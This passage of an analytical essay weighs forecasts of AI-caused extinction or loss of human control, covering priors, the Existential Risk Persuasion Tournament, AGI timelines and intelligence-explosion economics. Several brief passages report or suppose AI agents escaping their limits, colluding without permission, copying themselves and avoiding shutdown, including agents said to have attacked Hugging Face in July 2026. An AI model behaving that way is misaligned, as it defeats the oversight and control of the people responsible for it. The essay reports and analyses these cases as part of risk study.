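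Even if MacAskill is right, a turning point could be near. A century in which machines killed everyone, and nobody could have known how to stop them, would not be influential in his sense. Extinction this century would also mean that the astronomical number of future people never lived, which would make the claim he tests false. His prior therefore doesn't directly imply that extinction is unlikely. It counts more against the view that this century is both decisive and likely to be followed by a vast future if we act wisely.

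### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher who was then MacAskill's colleague at Oxford, replied in a comment on the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on its prior. The post had assumed that every century in some long stretch was equally likely to be the most influential, which put the chance that it is ours at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Ord thinks earlier centuries deserve more weight because some events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so if they happen in one century they can't happen in a later one.

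Suppose the chance of such an event is 1% in every century that humanity reaches. The chance that it happens in the first century is 1%. It can happen in the hundredth only if it hasn't happened in the previous ninety-nine, so the chance that it happens in the hundredth is 0.99⁹⁹ × 1%, or 0.37%.

Nobody knows the true chance per century, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession. After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without such an event, the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance for the next century. He prefers a variant that gives more initial weight to chances near zero and near one, which yields about 1 in 4,000. He then counts people instead of centuries. He takes people alive now to be about a twentieth of everyone who has lived, which raises the two answers to about 5% and 2.5%, thousands of times higher than the figures in the post.

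MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a world of only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first farmers or the first computers.

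Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty when the total population is known. He meant it for events such as extinction or a permanent fixing of values, where an early occurrence rules out a later one. He also objected that MacAskill's method proves too much. In the post, MacAskill had assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. That assumption is consistent with a 50% chance of extinction in the next hundred years, so it cannot by itself make extinction in that period almost impossible.

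MacAskill and Ord were mostly answering different questions. MacAskill asked whether we are among the people best placed to do good, while Ord asked whether a decisive event is coming. Ord's question is closer to the claim that AI will end human history, in the sense of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. His 5% is uncertain, though, because Laplace's rule is very sensitive to what one counts, and a record kept by survivors is weak evidence about extinction.

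### Growth that cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, also doubted such claims for years. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021), he wrote that their wildness was probably the main reason. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the present is unusual whatever happens next.

His argument in *This Can't Go On* starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries. At that rate, an economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size (1.02⁸²⁰⁰). The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

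Growth at this pace can therefore continue for about eighty more centuries at most, unless collapses interrupt it. It has lasted only about two so far, out of the roughly two or three thousand centuries that humans have existed. Karnofsky sees three ways it could end: growth could fade, it could speed up and reach the limits sooner, or a catastrophe could wreck the economy. Even if it fades, the twentieth and twenty-first centuries will probably remain among the fastest-growing of all time.

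According to Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, some readers objected that people can get richer without using more material. For example, a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. This is true and could delay the limit, but it is hard to imagine what a person would do with 10⁷⁰ times as much of anything, even songs.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky mentions that others told him to call back in a few thousand years. This is the better objection, because a limit on growth eighty centuries away shows that we live in an unusual era but gives no reason to pick this century over the next seventy-nine. The limit does counter deBoer's assumption that our time is ordinary, since most people who ever lived saw almost no growth, and most people in a very long future would see very little.

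MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument against his own position. When growth is fast, people invent things faster, which makes them more likely to invent something that decides the future. He says that anyone who gives even a 10% chance that the most influential time is a period of fast growth should also give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the roughly 10,000-year period we live in. Dividing that 10% equally among a hundred centuries gives ours a 1 in 1,000 chance, or 1 in 800 with Karnofsky's eighty centuries.

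### Starting from 1 in 1,000

A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. By Bayes's rule, evidence raises those odds to even if it is 999 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This ratio is called the Bayes factor.

Suppose the claim is that people will permanently lose control to AI this century, and that three pieces of evidence come in. Each is ten times as likely if the claim is true. The figures are invented, but the sum shows how quickly evidence can add up:

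- After one piece, the odds are 10 to 999, and the probability is 1%.
- After two, they are 100 to 999, or 9%.
- After three, they are 1,000 to 999, or just over 50%.

This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Three reports about the same AI model, or three essays that rely on the same growth curve, may provide little more evidence than one.

MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just passes the usual significance test has a Bayes factor of about 3. It would take seven such independent trials to raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 above 50%. He doubts that informal arguments about the future deserve more weight than one good trial. In his 2019 post, he allowed for somewhat stronger evidence. If one century in every hundred would have looked like the hinge of history to the people living in it, then seeing signs of a hinge has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise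 1 in 1,000 only to 9%. His own estimate, which he called made-up and unstable, was between 0.1% and 1%.

A factor of 999 can also come from a single observation. Alexander points out that a baby has about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain of it. The sign is strong evidence because almost nobody elsewhere sees it. Impressive new machines are weaker evidence of a turning point, because people have seen them in many decades that did not end human history in any sense.

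The table applies the same evidence to several of the priors to show how much the choice of prior matters. It can't be used to judge who is right, because the priors are for somewhat different claims.

| Prior | Factor needed for even odds | After a factor of 100 | After a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, 2020) | About 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 9% | 91% |
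| 5% (Ord) | 19 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 30% (Alexander) | 2.3 | 98% | 99.98% |

With a factor of 100, someone who starts from 1 in 1,000 still thinks the claim unlikely, while someone who starts from Ord's 5% thinks it probably true. With a factor of 10,000, both believe it. Someone who starts from 1 in 100 million would still doubt it, which is a reason to be very sure of the method behind such a low prior before adopting it.

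DeBoer's principle is therefore a fair reason to start with a low probability and ask for evidence that ordinary decades would rarely produce. Several years of 30% growth in world output would be such evidence for a break in growth, whichever prior one had chosen from the lower three rows. Nobody has seen such growth yet, and it would come too late to be of much use in predicting the break.

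## What forecasters predict, and how far to trust them

Someone who starts from a low probability of disaster still has to decide how much the evidence about AI should raise it. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risk and debated their estimates for four months. About half were specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters. Hardly anyone had changed their mind by the end, when the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

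### How the tournament worked

Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project had asked thousands of volunteers short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* recounts that the project picked the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. The experts came from universities, think tanks and industry. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap these numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI.

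Karger described the procedure to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, as Rodriguez and Harris (2024) record in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their numbers.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
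4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Everyone estimated the main dangers for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

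Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would not count as extinction, because about eight million would survive.

Nobody can be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for other things, including persuasive arguments, accurate short-range forecasts and good guesses about what other participants would say. Rewarding such guesses is called reciprocal scoring. It assumes that someone who doesn't know what a group of careful strangers will answer can do no better than work out the truth and expect the strangers to do the same. But if everybody expects everybody else to say 1%, then 1% wins the prize whether or not it is right. The participants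 who were best at guessing others' views gave lower probabilities for every danger. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may only have known what cautious people usually say.

Tetlock and Karger knew about these difficulties before they began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and nobody has a reliable substitute for the final outcome.

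### The estimates for 2100

Karger gave Rodriguez the main results. Where a row names a particular danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |
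| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

The two groups gave similar estimates in the row on natural causes, such as asteroids, which suggests that the experts don't exaggerate every danger. Alexander found that the groups also agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Their answers were similar when they could consult a long record and very different when they could not, as with AI.

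Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, while the experts expected one by 2046. Superforecasters thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts thought it would by 2038. The larger disagreement was about what would happen next. People who worried less expected regulation to hold back risky systems and thought researchers would probably manage to align AI, which means making it pursue what people want. Some also doubted that a hostile AI would bother to track down people in the remotest places. People who worried more thought alignment would be hard and that companies would use the systems anyway.

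Most AI experts thought even one year of 15% economic growth was unlikely this century. That is only half the roughly 30% a year it would take for AI to bring a break in growth as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

The forecasts here also depended heavily on definitions. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI will fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply. Yet they thought advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was more likely than not by 2060, so they evidently believed that AI could have all those abilities and still fall far short of replacing workers.

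None of these questions covers the loss of human control. If machines governed eight billion healthy people in 2100, forecasters who had predicted neither extinction nor catastrophe would still be right. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is therefore not evidence against Harari's view, since he expects people to survive but lose control of events.

### The sample and the wording

About 42% of the experts who stayed to the end had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money, has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), a reader pointed out that 51% of the experts who started had dropped out, compared with 19% of the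 superforecasters. People who think extinction is unlikely have less reason to spend months arguing about it, so the remaining experts may have been more worried than their colleagues.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was himself worried about AI, made the opposite complaint. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he said that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters assumed recent progress was the same hype as before. He also thought that covering 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Another participant remembered colleagues who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Using the median limits the effect of careless answers, but it doesn't help if most people have misunderstood the subject.

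The wording of the question could matter even more. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction was about 5% when they saw examples in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they saw examples as odds. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. In a reply to the announcement, an employee of the institute said the size of this effect had surprised the team, but they expected it to be smaller among experts, who had thought about the subject, and superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time. That is plausible, though an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimate by a factor of 750.

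The reading material may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, four of them exactly 5%. People tend to stay close to a number they have just read, even when they know it is arbitrary. If superforecasters resist this tendency better than experts do, part of the gap between the groups may come from the reading material.

### Why nobody moved

Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Reasonable people who respect each other's judgement should move closer when they find out that they disagree, so the superforecasters had some reason to raise their estimate and the specialists had some reason to lower theirs.

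One suggested explanation is that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation quite well. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was. The explanation could apply equally to the superforecasters, who would not live to find out whether their forecast of 0.38% was too low.

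Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were right. The AI experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival is only 1.027 times as likely on the superforecasters' view. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 and found people still alive in 2100 should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%.

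Before he saw the results, Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. He thought the tournament was a serious challenge to his view and lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He went no lower because he found the sceptics' arguments in McCluskey's account so weak. He joked that he was following the participants' example, since they had not deferred to each other.

### The first 38 results

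By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
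| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate. They were also less accurate about the cost of the largest training run by 2024, predicting $35 million while the experts predicted $65 million. In 2023, with more than a year of the forecast period left, a leaked estimate put GPT-4's training cost at $63 million.

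The four outcomes are a modest reason to prefer the experts to the superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. The same general improvement in language models produced all four, so they were not independent. If they amount to one surprise, it was between about 2 and 4 times as likely on the experts' view, depending on which of the four we use. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, but that ratio of 65 is too high because it treats the outcomes as independent.

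The superforecasters and the experts both expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, but the experts were further off.

| In 2024 | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in the year | 600,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

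The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, so the AI results alone give an unfair impression of their approach. Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The institute found a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

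Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting no change is hard to beat on such questions. But the same rule would have been right in nearly every year of human history while missing the few changes that mattered most, so a good score over three ordinary years is weak evidence that someone could predict a drastic change.

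The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but it was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of each danger by 2100. The most accurate people were about as likely to be worried as the least accurate.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

People who fear AI can use the missed benchmarks to argue that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is also too low. The argument needs several steps:

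1. Superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests.
2. So AI in general is improving faster than they expected.
3. So AI powerful enough to be dangerous will arrive sooner, or more probably, than they expected.
4. The sooner it arrives, the more likely it is to kill everyone.
5. So extinction is more likely than they said.

The record in the table establishes the opening claim. The second step is less certain, because a machine can pass a test without having the general ability that people associate with it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and could do nothing except play chess. Today's systems are much broader, and by 2026 they could pass examinations, write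 software and carry out long tasks. The second step is therefore much more reasonable for them than it would have been for Deep Blue, though a test score still doesn't measure how well a machine would run a factory.

Superforecasters already expected powerful AI this century, so the third step changes less than it seems to. Alexander breaks the danger into parts: people build human-level AI by 2100, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. He reads the tournament's answers as implying that superforecasters gave the first part a probability of about 80%. Their estimate of extinction then works out as

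0.8 × *q* = 0.38%

where *q* is the chance of extinction if human-level AI arrives. So *q* is about 0.48%. If the first part became certain, the estimate would rise from 0.38% to 0.48%. Nearly all of the superforecasters' confidence comes from *q*, and no mathematics test measures *q*.

The fourth step is plausible, since researchers would have less time to learn how to control the machines. The superforecasters partly accepted this, and their median estimate of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1% when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI will exist by 2070. So even if they had greatly underestimated the speed of AI, correcting that would, by their own answers, close only about a quarter of the gap between their estimate and the AI experts' 3%. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their old numbers.

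The superforecasters also chose *q*, perhaps out of the same habit of expecting little change that misled them about benchmarks. That is a fair reason to trust *q* less, but it doesn't show what *q* should be. The zero correlation between accuracy and worry is also evidence against assuming that people who were wrong about benchmarks are wrong about extinction. A reader who started with the superforecasters' estimate could reasonably raise it to about 1%, but to reach 10% or 20% she would need arguments about what goals powerful machines would have and whether people could stop them.

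The argument is stronger for a break in growth, because faster progress on mental tasks is at least one ingredient of very fast growth. But the forecasters could still be right that businesses will be slow to use AI.

### A smaller and longer argument

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people with more extreme views, half of them worried and half sceptical. They spent between 50 and 100 hours on the question of AI alone. The worried group put the danger by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger gave Rodriguez four possible explanations for the gap: the groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things in the next few years, disagreed about the more distant future, or disagreed about how fragile the world is in general.

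He thinks the evidence favours the last two. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments well, but they had not come much closer. To test the explanation about the next few years, the organisers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the sides together. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

One such event was a finding by METR, or a similar independent body, that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase. Their average estimate after the event has to equal the one they hold now, so the number *x* that they should hold if it does not happen satisfies

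0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

which makes *x* about 0.09%. They would almost certainly end the decade a hair less worried than they began it, while the worried group would regard the same quiet decade as only slightly encouraging.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their limits and worked together without permission, which is part of what this question describes. But OpenAI contained them, and the question is about machines that people cannot easily shut down. A sceptic can therefore say that the event in the question has not happened, though anyone who gave such behaviour a 1% chance should now consider it more likely.

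The fourth explanation also fits the main tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. Skill in computing has little to do with the danger of a new virus, but a general belief about how well governments and institutions cope with trouble would affect all three estimates.

The two sides agreed about powerful AI more than Karger had expected. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in at least 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy, and the worried group thought there was an 88% chance. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI will cause a disaster on the scale of extinction, or of losing half the population with a great fall in welfare.

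Rodriguez took this to mean that the two sides disagree mostly about when the danger will come, and that both have reason to take similar precautions. The comparison is a bit loose, because the thousand-year question covers other disasters besides extinction. Still, a 30% risk over ten centuries works out to about 3.5% per century if the risk is steady, far more than the 0.1% the sceptics gave for this century. Either they expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or they think AI might ruin the world without killing everyone.

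### Dates for AGI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median predicted year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

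Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's view, the experts gave AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, which is half of 80%. Their overall chance reaches 50% later, in whatever year they would give a 62.5% chance on the same assumption.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, but now they expect AGI three years sooner than the experts do. The panels and definitions are different, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters changed their minds. Both groups may still be predicting AGI too late. In another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

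Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The easier definition of weakly general AI explains some of the difference between the 2028 date and the institute's forecast. Definitions explain less of the difference for 2032, because that question requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, while the institute leaves out physical work. People who choose to forecast on Metaculus may also be keener on AI than the panel the institute recruited.

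None of these is a forecast of the end of human history, in any sense of the phrase. Someone could expect AGI in 2032 and also expect elected governments to be using it sensibly in 2100.

### The record of predictions about AI

Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Twenty years later they could not tidy a room, and they still cannot do every kind of human work. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. A list that simply marks the chess prediction "failed" leaves out that the event did happen.

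In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. That is close enough to interest people, but far enough away that the predictor will probably have retired before the prediction can be checked. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. People still claim that experts know no more than laymen about when human-level AI will arrive, but this paper is no longer evidence for it.

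Better surveys have not produced steady answers. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when they asked other researchers in the same survey when machines could do every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. Expert dates for AGI evidently depend a great deal on how the question is asked.

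These records show that individual dates deserve little confidence, but not whether the next wrong date will be too early or too late. Simon's prediction was far too early, while the 2022 forecasts about the mathematical olympiad were too late.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Tetlock doubted long-range forecasting before he began his work on superforecasters. Starting in the 1980s, he collected and scored tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than chance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he added that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance about five years out. He knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

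In Tetlock's contests, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. But the tournament's forecasts for 2100 were made 78 years ahead, which is far longer than 300 days.

In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons predicted it better than other experts did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage on their own subject, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster over time for forecasts about borders. So long-range knowledge is possible where things change slowly, as the number of nuclear states does, but AI has lately changed very fast.

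A list of predictions from 1967 is a little more encouraging. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge them and found that about 80% of the predictions on computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The predictions were about what engineers would build, though, and extinction or loss of control also depends on what governments, companies and perhaps the machines themselves would do.

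In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead that were clear enough to score. Most of those he found were too vague, few came with probabilities, and it was hard to tell whether the forecasters had chosen difficult questions or easy ones. He concluded that we can learn little from the historical record about how well people forecast over such periods. This lack of evidence is as much a problem for sceptics who call the risk of extinction negligible as for people who call it high.

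The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. In one, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

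## Whether slow adoption will limit AI's effects

Many forecasters who expect very capable AI this century do not expect explosive economic growth to follow. One common reason is that people, companies and governments take a long time to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their account of AI on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). If they are right, AI will not cause a sudden acceleration in economic growth or a sudden loss of human control, two of the meanings of "the end of human history". Their opponents reply that AI could transform AI research inside a few laboratories without anyone else adopting it.

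### How a normal technology spreads

By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It may change society greatly, but over decades and under human control. They separate four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in slides for a World Bank conference:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor that writes part of the program.
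3. Individuals start using the products. People who can't program, for example, make simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt. Software might become so personal that companies stop selling the same program to everybody.

Invention can be very fast, but adoption and adaptation depend on how quickly people learn, reorganise their businesses and come to trust a machine, so a better model does little to speed them up. Factory owners took about forty years to adopt and adapt to electric motors.

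Turning a method into a product can also be slow, because the product may have to work nearly every time. Epic, an American medical-records software company, sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on patients. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so some warnings came after the doctor had noticed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in fields like this, where mistakes can kill people.

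They also warn against judging AI's usefulness by exams or by the number of people who have tried it. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam in 2023, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The essay makes a separate argument about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They think businesses will want this supervision because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. In a passage that Stephens quotes, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

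Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity because a motor could not simply take over a worker's job. The comparison with AI is weaker for office work, since a system that reads the same emails and uses the same programs as an office worker might need much less rebuilding. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress published in the same month as the essay, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. This is a good objection to the claim that adoption must take decades. It is weaker for work where somebody is legally responsible for mistakes, because a hospital that lets a machine prescribe drugs still has to decide who pays if a wrong prescription kills a patient.

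### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, only modestly over ten years. Like Crafts's calculation for steam, his multiplies the share of work affected by the saving on that work to get the gain to the economy.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
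| Share of work, by value, that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Part of that work where AI would be profitable within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of the costs | 53.5% |
| All four multiplied | 0.66% |

The 0.66% gain is for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered it to 0.53% because he thought later tasks would be harder for AI to learn than those in early experiments. Allowing for extra investment, he expected AI to raise total output by roughly 1% over the ten years.

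His figures came from studies of early systems. The 27% saving was an average across experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and the 23% came from research on computer vision, a different kind of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That would save them between 29% and 50% of their time. But these workers were estimating their own productivity, and a 2025 experiment had found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

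Nobody can yet say whether Acemoglu was right, because his forecast runs to 2034 and ordinary swings in productivity hide a change of 0.07% a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, which fits Acemoglu's forecast. But on average they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is most of the gain he forecast for ten.

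Updating the figures changes the estimate less than one might expect. If AI is profitable for twice as many tasks and saves twice as much on each, the gain is 2.6%. If AI did every affected task with no labour cost, the gain would be 10.6%, or about 1% a year for ten years. This calculation gives a higher gain only if AI affects much more than a fifth of all work.

Acemoglu's calculation counts savings on existing work and leaves out new discoveries, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. It therefore could not have produced a break in growth, whatever AI did to the tasks it covers. People who expect explosive growth think discoveries will matter most, beginning with discoveries about AI itself.

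### Research that does not wait for customers

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, so progress keeps accelerating. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how better software alone could cause one. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

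A company that developed an AI system as good as an expert researcher could run many copies of it at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if each copy cost about as much to run as today's systems. Companies now employ a few thousand such researchers. The copies would make the software more efficient, so the same computers could run more and better copies. Unlike a new chip, better software doesn't need a factory, so a company can use it in the next experiment almost at once.

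The loop accelerates only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. The formula for the growth of knowledge, *L*/*A*^*β*, applies here if *A* is the efficiency of the software and *L* is replaced by *L*^*λ*, where *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Once programs running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research, doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers, *L*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), which rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*. Economists write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*.

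With *β* at 3, as in the American economy, and *λ* at 1, *r* is only about a third, and progress would fade. For AI software, *r* seems to be higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But these estimates come from limited data, and the lowest is close enough to 1 that if it were modestly too high, progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

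### The slow fifth

The slowest step can hold back even very productive research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work 100 times faster but cannot speed up the other 20. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times as fast as before. Even if AI did the 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is five times as fast.

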